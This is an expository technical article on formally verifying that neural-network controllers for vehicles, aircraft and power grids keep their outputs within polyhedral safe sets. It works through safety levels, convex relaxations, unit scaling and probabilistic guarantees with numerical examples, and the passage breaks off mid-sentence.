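# Verifying that learned controllers stay within polyhedral safe sets

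## Learned controllers and why their safe sets are described as polyhedra

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process. Examples include cars with automated steering, aircraft on autopilot and electric power grids. The software that chooses the actions is called the controller. Mathematically, it is a function that maps measurements (a speed, a heading, a camera image) to commands (a steering angle, a generator setting). The function runs again a fraction of a second later, when the physical process has changed.

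Engineers traditionally derived that function from equations of motion. A learned controller is a control law that a computer fits to data or finds by trial and error, and today it is usually a neural network. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) studies networks that turn images from a car's front camera directly into a steering value. Nobody could write such a rule by hand, and it is hard to vouch for. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot controllers, lists common complaints about these networks: people struggle to interpret them, they perform worse in situations unlike their training data, and small malicious changes to the input can mislead them.

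Showing that a controller stays within its limits requires stating those limits precisely. The safe set is the set of outputs or states that the engineers regard as acceptable. It could have any shape, but most verification work uses polyhedra, which are sets defined by a finite list of linear inequalities.

### A network made of flat pieces

A feed-forward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry:

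hˡ = σ(Wˡhˡ⁻¹ + cˡ), with h⁰ = x, the input.

A ReLU network's activation function is the rectified linear unit, σ(u) = max{0, u}, which the last layer usually omits. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2023) calls this function the most common choice in current networks.

Every ReLU unit is either on, passing its value along unchanged, or off, passing along zero. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a single affine function, y = Mx + m. The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per unit, so they form a polyhedron. The network is therefore affine on each of many polyhedral pieces, which join up without gaps. For example, the network y = max{0, x} − 2·max{0, x − 1} is flat for negative x, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and has slope −1 after that, so its two units give three pieces. Larger networks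 can have a huge number of pieces. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses networks that have become a standard test case. Each has 300 ReLU units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns. Most of these patterns never occur, but many do.

### Half-spaces, polyhedra and polytopes

A straight line divides a plane into two half-spaces. A half-space is the set of points y with aᵀy + b ≥ 0, where the vector a points into the half-space and the number b shifts the line. A polyhedron is the region where several half-spaces overlap. For example, three lines can bound a triangle, and two crossing lines can bound a wedge that extends forever. A bounded polyhedron, such as the triangle, is called a polytope. Its flat sides are called facets and its corners are called vertices.

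Stacking the inequalities as rows of a matrix gives the standard form of a polyhedral safe set,

S = {y : Ay + b ≥ 0}.

Many authors instead write Cy ≤ d, which is equivalent with A = −C and b = d. Every polyhedron is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies within it.

### Why engineers choose polyhedra

Most limits that engineers specify apply to one quantity at a time. A steering actuator that turns at most 0.5 radians in either direction gives two rows, u + 0.5 ≥ 0 and 0.5 − u ≥ 0. A car that may stray at most 0.9 metres from the middle of its lane gives two more, on its lateral position. A grid operator who wants a voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value needs v − 0.95 ≥ 0 and 1.05 − v ≥ 0. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a power-grid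 benchmark that includes upper and lower bounds on voltage magnitudes and on each generator's output. An affine constraint can also involve several quantities. For example, the two-second rule for following another car is d − 2v ≥ 0, where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second.

Networks that choose from a fixed set of options can also have polyhedral safe sets. An ACAS Xu network outputs five scores, and the aircraft receives the turn advisory with the lowest score. Advisory 1 is chosen exactly when y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₁, y₄ − y₁ and y₅ − y₁ are all nonnegative, so its region of the output space is an intersection of four half-spaces. Image classifiers usually choose the highest score, which reverses the signs but still gives polyhedral regions. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) cites such label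 regions as a common source of polyhedral safe sets. "Always issue advisory 1" is therefore a polyhedral requirement, but "never issue advisory 1" is not, because it requires only that *some* other score be lower.

Polyhedra are also convenient for computation. Suppose an analyst has enclosed the possible outputs of a network in a polytope P and wants to know whether aᵀy + b ≥ 0 holds everywhere in P. The analyst can check this by minimising aᵀy + b over P. This is a linear program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024), in *Polyhedral Control Design*, point to methods of this kind that handle thousands or even millions of facets. The minimum always occurs at some vertex, but a solver does not have to list the vertices, which can far outnumber the facets. A cube in n dimensions has 2n facets and 2ⁿ vertices, so upper and lower bounds on 30 quantities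 give 60 inequalities and more than a billion vertices.

Solving a linear program also gives a proof that the answer is correct. Write P as {y : Fy + g ≥ 0}, and suppose a solver finds nonnegative multipliers z with Fᵀz = a. Then aᵀy = zᵀFy ≥ −gᵀz for every y in P, so b − gᵀz is a guaranteed lower bound on aᵀy + b, and the best z makes it exact. For the triangle y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0, 1 − y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and the constraint 2 − y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, the multipliers (0, 0, 1) give the bound 2 − 1 = 1, which a reader can check by hand without trusting the solver. However, a network's true output set is usually not convex, so the linear program applies to one piece of the network at a time, or to an enclosure of the output set.

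Polyhedra also remain polyhedra under the operations that an analysis performs on them. The intersection of two polyhedra is described by their combined list of inequalities, so a lane limit from one engineering team and a speed limit from another can be combined without further computation. Some inequalities may then be redundant, and linear programming can remove them, as *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) notes. An affine map also takes a polyhedron to a polyhedron, so each affine piece of a ReLU network maps its polyhedron of inputs to a polyhedron of outputs.

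However, an affine image of a polytope can need far more inequalities than the original. The diamond |y₁| + … + |yₙ| ≤ 1 has 2n vertices, so it is the affine image of a simplex (the generalised triangle) with 2n facets, but the diamond has 2ⁿ facets. When n is 20, the number of inequalities grows from 40 to 1,048,576. An analysis adds two polytopes point by point whenever it accounts for a bounded disturbance, and this also takes a lot of computation, according to *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019).

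The last reason is that polyhedral safe sets suit the verification software. Verification tools read problems in a common format, VNN-LIB, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) observes that the conditions on inputs and outputs are most commonly linear. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the safe set itself. If the safe set is defined by a₁ᵀy + b₁ ≥ 0, a₂ᵀy + b₂ ≥ 0 and so on, the file describes a permitted input whose output y satisfies a₁ᵀy + b₁ < 0 *or* a₂ᵀy + b₂ < 0, and so on for the remaining rows. If the tool proves that no such input exists, the network is safe.

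Sources disagree about how much the first version of the VNN-LIB format could express. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, among other things, while *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions as having the same arithmetic. In any case, practitioners worked around the format's limits. For example, one aircraft taxiing benchmark needed to compare a controller's output with an affine function of its input, so its developers passed the input through to the output and added a linear layer to do the arithmetic.

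This reason is weaker than it was a year ago. Roy and colleagues' grammar allows products of variables, and therefore nonlinear constraints. The 2026 competition also had a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark that exists only in the new version. But that benchmark was in the secondary track, and tool developers still used the old version of a benchmark when they found constructs their tools could not handle.

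### What the restriction costs

Many real safe sets have curved edges or holes, which a polyhedron cannot have. Anderson and Sojoudi, whose work on random inputs starts from a polyhedral safe set, give two arguments that restricting safe sets to polyhedra is harmless. Both arguments are mathematically correct, but each has drawbacks.

In their 2020 draft, they note that an analyst can always replace an arbitrary safe set with a convex polyhedron that fits inside it. Every point in the polyhedron is then also in the true safe set, but some safe points are left out. For example, a tyre can supply only a limited total force, whatever the mix of braking and cornering, so the car's forward and sideways accelerations, p and q, must stay in a disc, p² + q² ≤ r². The largest square inside the disc covers 64% of it, a regular octagon 90%, and a regular 16-sided polygon 97%. A controller that brakes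 hard in a bend may land in the part of the disc outside the polygon, and the analysis will then flag a safe manoeuvre as unsafe.

A few more sides fix the problem in the plane, but not in higher dimensions. The largest cube inside a six-dimensional ball fills less than 6% of it, and in ten dimensions it fills only 0.4%. More facets help, but Houska and colleagues note that the number of inequalities needed for a given accuracy in general grows exponentially with the dimension. The approach fails outright for some sets, such as those defined by nonlinear equations. The power-grid benchmark also requires the power arriving at each node of the network to equal the power leaving it, and the solutions of this nonlinear equation form a curved surface with no thickness. A convex polyhedron that fits inside such a surface can be as small as a single point. The benchmark avoids this by requiring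 only that the worst violation stay below a tolerance.

In the later version of the work, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi take a different approach. When the safe set is {y : aᵀg(y) + b ≥ 0} for some nonlinear function g, they treat g as one more layer. The network becomes f′(x) = g(f(x)), and its safe set becomes the half-space {z : aᵀz + b ≥ 0}. An output of f is safe exactly when the corresponding output of f′ is safe.

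The difficulty has only moved from the safe set into the function, and the power-grid benchmark shows how much can move. The first part of its network predicts the operating point of the grid using only matrix multiplications and ReLU units. The second part computes how badly the prediction violates each constraint, which takes squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids. The benchmark's designers built these into the network because the specification format had no trigonometric functions. The combined function is no longer affine on polyhedral pieces, so a verifier has to bound each sine and square separately and accept the looseness of those bounds. The effect depends on the verification method. An extra layer has little effect on methods that only run inputs through the network and examine the outputs, such as Anderson and Sojoudi's main method. They warn that their results that use the network's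 architecture require more care once g is part of it.

### Obstacles

The most common safe set that is not a polyhedron is the region outside a polyhedral obstacle. For example, a robot at position y avoids a square obstacle centred at the origin, with sides at −1 and 1 in both directions, if at least one of these inequalities holds: y₁ − 1 ≥ 0, −y₁ − 1 ≥ 0, y₂ − 1 ≥ 0 or −y₂ − 1 ≥ 0. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 0) are both safe, but their midpoint is the centre of the obstacle, so no convex set, and therefore no polyhedron, can contain both points and exclude the obstacle.

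Molnar (2025), in *Navigating Polytopes with Safety*, treats such regions as unions of convex polyhedra. Where every inequality must hold, the smallest of the affine expressions has to be nonnegative; where any one of them suffices, the largest does. An L-shaped obstacle then takes six affine expressions, ψ₁ to ψ₆, and the robot is clear of it when

max{ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, ψ₄, min{ψ₅, ψ₆}} ≥ 0,

with the inner minimum describing the notch of the L. A crossroads, as the union of two straight roads, is the larger of two minima.

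Cars must meet polyhedral and non-polyhedral requirements at once. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) requires each vehicle's state to stay in its own polyhedron, a condition of the form Ay + b ≥ 0. It also requires that the automated car's outline never overlap another vehicle's, which does not have that form.

If the route planner has already decided to pass on the left, an analyst can use the half-space to the left of the obstacle as the safe set, though this forbids every other way round. Alternatively, an extra layer can encode the union in the network. Since max{u, v} = v + max{0, u − v}, a handful of additional ReLU units can compute z, the largest of the four expressions for the square, and the safe set becomes the single inequality z ≥ 0. The enlarged network is still a ReLU network, affine on polyhedral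 pieces, but it has more of them. Tools that search for counterexamples may not need the extra units, because they can search directly for an output in the square, which must satisfy four inequalities at once. This is, if anything, a simpler query than the one for a polyhedral safe set, where a counterexample may violate any one of several inequalities.

### Ellipsoids and smooth level sets

An ellipsoid, {y : (y − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(y − c) ≤ 1}, with centre c and shape matrix Q, describes a rounded region with a single inequality in any number of dimensions. It can represent the tyre-grip disc exactly, but it fits a pair of actuator limits poorly because the region they allow has corners. The intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so each additional requirement adds another approximation. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) mentions efficient algorithms that find ellipsoids just inside or just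 outside the true result, but the errors accumulate.

Ellipsoids are easier to compute with as enclosures of the outputs than as safe sets. If an ellipsoid encloses the outputs and the safe set is a polyhedron, the minimum of aᵀy + b is aᵀc + b − √(aᵀQa), which requires no solver. If a polytope encloses the outputs and the safe set is an ellipsoid, the analyst has to maximize a quadratic over the polytope. The maximum occurs at a vertex, but every known algorithm for finding it takes exponential time in the worst case.

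Smooth level sets, {x : h(x) ≥ 0} for a differentiable function h, can take almost any shape. Designers like them because some methods steer by the gradient of h, and the minimum of several affine functions has no gradient where two of them tie. Molnar replaces the minimum of N expressions with

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κψ₁) + … + e^(−κψ_N)),

which never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most (ln N)/κ. The safe region loses a little at its corners: with two walls and κ = 5, h is about −0.14 at the exact corner, where the true minimum is 0. A larger κ sharpens the corner and makes the gradient change more abruptly. For obstacles the approximation errs the other way. The smoothed maximum is too large, and would admit some unsafe positions, so Molnar subtracts a buffer. With κ = 5 and a buffer parameter of 0.7, a simulated robot went round the L-shaped obstacle without touching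 it. What the analyst gives up is the linear program, since minimising a curved h over a polytope is in general much harder.

### Safe commands and safe states

In the inequality Ay + b ≥ 0, y can be either the controller's command or the vehicle's resulting state, and the two are easy to confuse. Parameshwaran and Wang constrain commands, requiring the steering value to be negative for every image of a left-hand bend. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) also constrain commands in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, where a robot close to an obstacle must not take a particular action. Fan and colleagues instead constrain states. Their vehicle has six state variables (two for position, then heading, forward speed, lateral speed and yaw rate) and two commands, acceleration and steering angle. A model of the dynamics relates commands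 to states by setting the next state to the current state plus f(x, u)·Δt.

A command can satisfy every limit on commands and still lead to an unsafe state. For example, suppose a car is in the middle of its lane, travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing 0.1 radians off the lane's direction. If the controller holds the wheel straight, the steering command is zero, which is within any actuator range, but the car drifts sideways at 2 metres per second and crosses its 0.9-metre margin in less than half a second. Because a command's safety depends on the state, some design methods compute a new polyhedron of allowed commands at every state.

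Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these networks checks the advisory for a given encounter geometry, whereas preventing collisions, the system's purpose, depends on the whole sequence of advisories and movements. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight, and still found the early prototype unsafe. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites proofs of collision avoidance for two related open-source networks, HCAS and VCAS.

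A model of the dynamics can sometimes turn a question about states into one about a network's outputs. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines the controller, dynamics and safety constraints of nine control tasks into single networks. Each task has two to six state variables. The input can be any state in a bounded region, and the output must satisfy two inequalities.

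## The safety level: a minimum over affine constraints

An output can satisfy Ay + b ≥ 0 comfortably or only just. The slack of constraint i is the number aᵢᵀy + bᵢ, which is positive inside the half-space, zero on its edge and negative outside. The safety level of an output is its smallest slack:

s(y) = minᵢ (aᵢᵀy + bᵢ).

Anderson and Sojoudi give this definition in an appendix on general polyhedra. The body of their paper treats a single constraint, for which s(y) is aᵀy + b. The smallest slack is nonnegative exactly when every slack is, so y is safe exactly when s(y) ≥ 0.

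The size of the level is useful as well as its sign. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h. A pass-or-fail test gives the same answer for a run that peaks at 60 as for one that peaks at 119, but the slacks are 60 and 1. Engineers use the size of the level to look for faults in simulated systems. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes how a program keeps adjusting the inputs to lower the level until it drops below zero or time runs out. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) does the same for neural networks, using a general-purpose optimiser to search for negative values of a function of this kind.

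### A throttle and a brake

Consider a controller with one input x, between −1 and 1, which stands for the acceleration that a driver asks for. The network has two outputs, the throttle y₁ = ReLU(x) and the brake y₂ = ReLU(−x), and three constraints:

y₁ + 0.5 ≥ 0, y₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 and 1.2 − y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.

Neither command may fall below −0.5, and their total may not exceed 1.2. These limits make the safe set a triangle with corners at (−0.5, −0.5), (1.7, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.7). The controller never presses both pedals at once, so its output set is an L made of two line segments from the origin, one to (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1).

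| Input x | Throttle slack | Brake slack | Slack on the total | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One command is always zero, so the smaller of the throttle and brake slacks is always 0.5. The other command equals |x|, so the slack on the total is 1.2 − |x|. The safety level is therefore s = min(0.5, 1.2 − |x|). It stays at 0.5 until |x| reaches 0.7, then falls linearly to 0.2 at |x| = 1.

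### The worst case over all outputs

The worst-case safety level is the lowest level over the output set Y:

r* = inf s(y), taken over all y in Y.

The infimum r* is the greatest number that no level falls below, and it equals the minimum whenever a lowest level exists. For the throttle and brake, r* = 0.2. Every output is safe if r* ≥ 0. If r* < 0, at least one output has a negative level and is unsafe, so knowing r* exactly would be enough to decide whether every output is safe.

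If the engineers lower the cap on the total from 1.2 to 0.95, the level becomes min(0.5, 0.95 − |x|) and r* = −0.05. The controller violates this cap whenever |x| exceeds 0.95.

The definition of r* contains two minima, one over outputs and one over constraints, and their order does not matter:

r* = minᵢ inf (aᵢᵀy + bᵢ), with the infimum again over all y in Y.

Both formulas give the same value because each finds the smallest slack in a table with a row for every constraint and a column for every output. An analyst can therefore take the constraints one at a time. In the example, the minima for the three constraints are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so r* = 0.2. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this to reduce a safe set with many inequalities to one optimisation problem per inequality. A computer can solve these problems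 in parallel, and the separate answers show which limits the controller might break.

The safety level is also a concave function of y. For any two outputs y and z, and any λ between 0 and 1,

s(λy + (1 − λ)z) ≥ λs(y) + (1 − λ)s(z).

Each slack is affine, so its value at the blended point is the same blend of its values at y and z. Those two values are at least s(y) and s(z), so every slack at the blended point is at least that blend of s(y) and s(z). The safety level is the smallest slack, so it meets the same bound. For example, the origin has level 0.5 and (1, 0) has level 0.2, which average to 0.35. The point halfway between them has level 0.5.

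Replacing an output set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, therefore does not lower the worst level. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of outputs, so its level is no lower than r*. For example, the hull of the L is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its worst level is still 0.2. For a polyhedral safe set, an analyst who could compute the hull of the outputs could use it and get the same worst level.

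Although the level is concave in y, r* is not easy to compute, because the analyst controls the input x and the network that maps x to y is not affine. For instance, the throttle slack ReLU(x) + 0.5 is flat for negative x and then rises, so it is convex in x. In larger networks the level can have many local minima, and a search that only goes downhill may stop at one that is not the lowest.

### Obstacles turn the minimum into a maximum

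For an obstacle, where any one inequality is enough, the level is the largest slack, as in Molnar's formulas.

The swap fails when the inner minimum is replaced by a maximum. For the square obstacle with sides at −1 and 1, suppose the robot can end up at (−2, 0) or (2, 0). Both positions are safe, with level 1. Minimizing each expression separately over the two positions gives −3 for y₁ − 1 and −y₁ − 1, and −1 for y₂ − 1 and −y₂ − 1. The largest of these four minima is −1, but the true worst level is 1.

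The result is still a valid lower bound, because

maxᵢ inf (aᵢᵀy + bᵢ) ≤ inf maxᵢ (aᵢᵀy + bᵢ).

If a single inequality holds for every output, the robot is clear of the obstacle. But this argument can only certify a robot that always stays on the same side of the obstacle. Using the convex hull does not work either, because it includes the centre of the obstacle, where the level is −1.

The remedy is to treat the inequalities together. If a polytope encloses the robot's possible positions y, the analyst can minimise a new variable t over all y in the polytope, subject to t ≥ aᵢᵀy + bᵢ for every i. This single linear program gives the lowest value of the largest slack over the polytope.

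Two requirements on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, both from Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' work, show the difference. Both apply when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. One caps the score for "clear of conflict", y₁, at 1500, so its level is the single slack 1500 − y₁. The other requires that y₁ never be strictly the highest of the five scores. Since these networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score, this means that "clear of conflict" must never be the least recommended advisory. Its level is

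max{y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅} − y₁.

Checking the four differences separately would succeed only if the same advisory scored at least as high as "clear of conflict" for every permitted input. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues avoid this requirement by minimising the whole expression.

Some safe sets need both a maximum and a minimum. *ShardNet* (2026) considers controllers whose outputs must stay in a union of polyhedra, which may change with the input. The level is then the largest of several minima, as for Molnar's crossroads. If each of the two roads there has two edges, a car is off the road when it is beyond an edge of each road. That gives four combinations of edges, one for each corner of the crossroads, and each is an obstacle problem like the square. Ten polyhedra with six rows each would give 6¹⁰ combinations, about 60 million. *ShardNet* avoids checking them all by building the network so that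 it can only produce outputs in the union.

### How units change the level

Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number changes its slack but not which points satisfy it. If we multiply both sides of the cap on throttle and brake by 10, it becomes 12 − 10y₁ − 10y₂ ≥ 0, and its lowest slack rises from 0.2 to 2. The smallest slack across all constraints is then the 0.5 of the pedal limits, so r* rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With the cap at 0.95, the same scaling takes r* from −0.05 to −0.5. In both cases, the scaling leaves the controller, its safe set and the sign of r* unchanged.

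Changing a constraint's units can unintentionally change the safety level and which constraint is tightest. Suppose a car travels at 28 metres per second, 60 metres behind another, under the two-second rule d − 2v ≥ 0 and a speed limit of 30 metres per second. The gap rule has slack 4 and the speed limit has slack 2, so the level is 2 and the speed limit is the tightest constraint. If the engineers write the speed limit in kilometres per hour, its slack becomes 7.2, so the level is 4 and the gap rule is the tightest.

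*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a level combining different physical units has no direct physical meaning, and suggests first making every quantity dimensionless, for example by dividing by known operating bounds. The choice of bounds matters, as an example in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows. A car must either keep its speed below 50 for ten seconds or take its engine above 2700 rpm within thirty. In one run the speed never exceeds 5 and the engine never exceeds 1000 rpm, so the slacks are 45 and −1700 and the level is 45. Dividing by 2100, the largest slack that either condition can have, gives about 0.02, which suggests that the car barely met the requirement. Dividing the speed slack by its own maximum of 50 instead gives 0.9.

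Mismatched scales also interfere with searches for violations. Zhang and colleagues consider the rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4000 rpm. The level at each moment is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. The engine term can run into the thousands and the speed term only into the tens, so the engine term often masks the speed term during the search. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes this worse, since 4000 becomes 240,000. Their algorithm keeps the terms separate. At each step, it picks one term to reduce and measures progress against that term's own earlier values. In their experiments, changing units then made almost no difference.

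### When the level is a distance

The distance from a point y to the plane aᵀy + b = 0 is |aᵀy + b| / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. If the analyst divides each row of A, and the matching entry of b, by the length of that row, every slack becomes a distance. For a safe point, s(y) is then the distance to the boundary of the safe set, because a ball of that radius around y fits inside every half-space and touches the edge of the tightest one. In the throttle-and-brake example, the cap on the total has the row (−1, −1), of length √2, so its worst slack of 0.2 becomes 0.14, the straight-line distance from the output (1, 0) to the edge of the safe set.

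If the rows are not normalised, the smallest slack can misstate the distance to the boundary. *Chebyshev center* (Skaf, Mohan and Zeng, 2014) computes the largest disc inside a four-sided polygon whose constraint rows each have length √5. The disc is centred at the origin, where all four slacks equal 1, but its radius is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The distance also depends on the units of y. If one coordinate is in metres and another in metres per second, the distance mixes the two, so the coordinates need a common scale before the rows are normalised.

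For an unsafe point, −s(y) is only a lower bound on the distance to the safe set. The point has to move at least that far to satisfy its most violated constraint, but it may have to move further to satisfy the others. Suppose the safe set is the quarter-plane where y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0. The point (1, 1) violates each constraint by 1, so −s = 1, but the nearest safe point is the origin, √2 away. The gap can be much larger at sharper corners. If the safe set is a wedge with a 10-degree angle, a point 1 unit beyond its tip, on the line through its middle, violates each constraint by only 0.087. Its distance to the safe set is 1, more than 11 times −s.

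A theorem of Hoffman limits how bad this can get. Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019), in *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, study the smallest constant H for which the distance to a polyhedron is never more than H times the size of the violation. With the violation measured by −s, this gives

−s(y) ≤ distance from y to S ≤ H · (−s(y))

for every unsafe y. Their formula gives H = √2 for the quarter-plane and about 11.5 for the 10-degree wedge, so both examples are as bad as their corners allow. The constant depends on A but not on b, so moving a limit does not change it unless the safe set becomes empty. However, Peña and colleagues call its computation "notoriously difficult". It takes a single convex optimisation if some direction leads away from all the edges at once, as in a wedge. A bounded polytope has no such direction, and the formula then has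 to consider many subsets of the constraints.

The gap disappears when each constraint limits one coordinate and the analyst measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The point (1, 1) then lies exactly 1 from the quarter-plane. In an example of this kind from Chalupa and colleagues, a signal has to stay within 0.5 of some constant value for eight time units, but over its best eight units it ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. Half that range is 0.625, so the signal's level is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, and the smallest repair moves its peaks down and its troughs up by 0.125.

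### The margin of a classifier

Suppose a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and let c be the correct class. The constraints are y_c − yⱼ ≥ 0 for every other class j, so the safety level is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Machine-learning researchers call this the margin. If the correct class scores 2.0 and the others score 1.4 and −0.3, the slacks are 0.6 and 2.3, and the margin is 0.6.

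*Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) writes the constraints with one row per class, including the correct class, whose row reduces to 0 ≥ 0. This row doesn't affect whether all the inequalities hold, but its slack is always zero, so the safety level could never be positive. An analyst who wants the margin has to drop this row.

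Every remaining row has length √2, so the margin divided by √2 is the distance to the nearest tie with another class, measured in the space of scores rather than of images or sensor readings. Multiplying the weights and constants of the last layer by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any decision, so a large margin is not evidence of a robust classifier unless we know the scale of the scores.

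### Bounds from a surrogate output set

Computing r* exactly is hard because deciding whether every output of a ReLU network is safe is NP-complete. Approximating it is also hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers the maximum of a ReLU network with two or more layers over a polyhedron of inputs. Finding this maximum is the same as finding the lowest slack with the sign reversed. Let d be the number of inputs and N the size of the description of the network and the polyhedron. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm can approximate the maximum within any multiplicative factor in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), for any function ρ. The exponent of N must therefore grow at least in proportion to d.

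Analysts therefore often replace the output set Y with a simpler set Ŷ, which Anderson and Sojoudi call a surrogate output set, and compute

r̂(Ŷ) = inf s(y), taken over all y in Ŷ.

If Ŷ contains Y, then r̂(Ŷ) ≤ r*, because adding points to a set cannot raise the minimum over it. If this certified lower bound is nonnegative, so is r*, and every output is safe. If Ŷ is convex, swapping the order of the minima reduces the calculation to one convex problem per constraint, each of which is a linear program if Ŷ is a polytope.

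A negative bound does not establish whether the controller is safe. Suppose an analyst encloses the throttle-and-brake outputs in the square where both commands lie between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), which represents full throttle and full brake together, the slack on the total is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. This gives a bound of −0.8, but the controller never commands that combination, and the true value is 0.2. If the cap on the total is lowered from 1.2 to 0.95, the bound is −1.05 and the controller is unsafe.

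The convex hull of the outputs gives r* exactly, so all the error comes from the parts of Ŷ outside the hull. Anderson and colleagues explain that the most popular enclosure, which replaces each ReLU unit with linear inequalities, is often loose enough to include unsafe points even when the network is safe.

Upper bounds are much easier to find. The level of any output the network produces is at least r*, so running the network once gives an upper bound. If that level is negative, the run is a counterexample. For the original throttle and brake, the square gives a lower bound of −0.8 on r*, and a single run at x = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.5. The result is inconclusive when the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is not. Branch-and-bound methods then split the problem into parts and bound each part separately, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks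 using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes.

### Levels for random inputs

The worst case may be very rare. If the input is a random variable X, such as a sensor reading with noise, the output f(X) is random too. The probabilistic safety level is the largest level that the output reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

r̄(ε) = sup{r : P(s(f(X)) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε}.

If r̄(ε) > 0, a random output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

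The worst-case level r* never exceeds r̄(ε). Every possible output has a level of at least r*, so s(f(X)) ≥ r* with probability 1, which is at least 1 − ε. That makes r* one of the values of r over which the definition of r̄(ε) takes the supremum. The two are equal when ε = 0 and the network is continuous.

Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For the original throttle and brake, r̄(ε) = 0.2 + ε until it levels off at 0.5. With the cap at 0.95, r̄(ε) begins as −0.05 + ε. A tolerance of 0.1 then gives r̄ = 0.05, so the controller passes the probabilistic test although r* is negative. This result depends heavily on the distribution. If x is instead uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1, r* is still −0.05, but half the outputs are unsafe and r̄(0.1) falls to −0.04.

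For some distributions, r* is useless. If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, x has no upper limit, so neither does the total command, and r* is minus infinity. But |x| stays below 1.03 with probability 0.99, so with the cap at 1.2, r̄(0.01) is about 0.17. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore prefer r̄ for random noise, but they warn that its probabilistic guarantee can fail completely against an adversary who chooses the input.

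Surrogate sets also give lower bounds on r̄(ε), even if they don't contain every output. An ε-cover is a set that contains the random output with probability at least 1 − ε. If Ŷ is an ε-cover, then every output in Ŷ has level at least r̂(Ŷ), so the random output reaches that level with probability at least 1 − ε. Therefore r̂(Ŷ) ≤ r̄(ε). Finding an ε-cover usually means sampling the network.

Unlike r*, the probabilistic level is not the smallest of the levels for the separate constraints. Suppose the engineers replace the cap on the total with separate caps, 0.95 − y₁ ≥ 0 and 0.95 − y₂ ≥ 0, and every x between −1 and 1 is again equally likely. Each cap fails with probability 0.025, so at a tolerance of 0.03 each passes on its own with a level of 0.01. But the caps fail for different inputs, so the probability that at least one fails is 0.05, and the true r̄(0.03) is −0.02. Anderson and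 Sojoudi's 2020 draft says only that its results apply to each row individually. The appendix to the later version divides the tolerance ε equally among the n constraints. Here each cap gets 0.015, and its level at that tolerance is −0.02.

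## Proof by exact computation over the network's linear pieces

Given a list of a ReLU network's affine pieces, an analyst can compute the worst-case safety level r* exactly by minimising each slack over each piece and taking the smallest result. This works whenever the permitted inputs form a polytope or a union of polytopes, though the number of pieces is the main obstacle.

### Splitting the inputs

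The analyst starts with the whole input polytope and goes through the network one layer at a time. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum that it receives, before the ReLU function. For each neuron, and each piece found so far, the analyst

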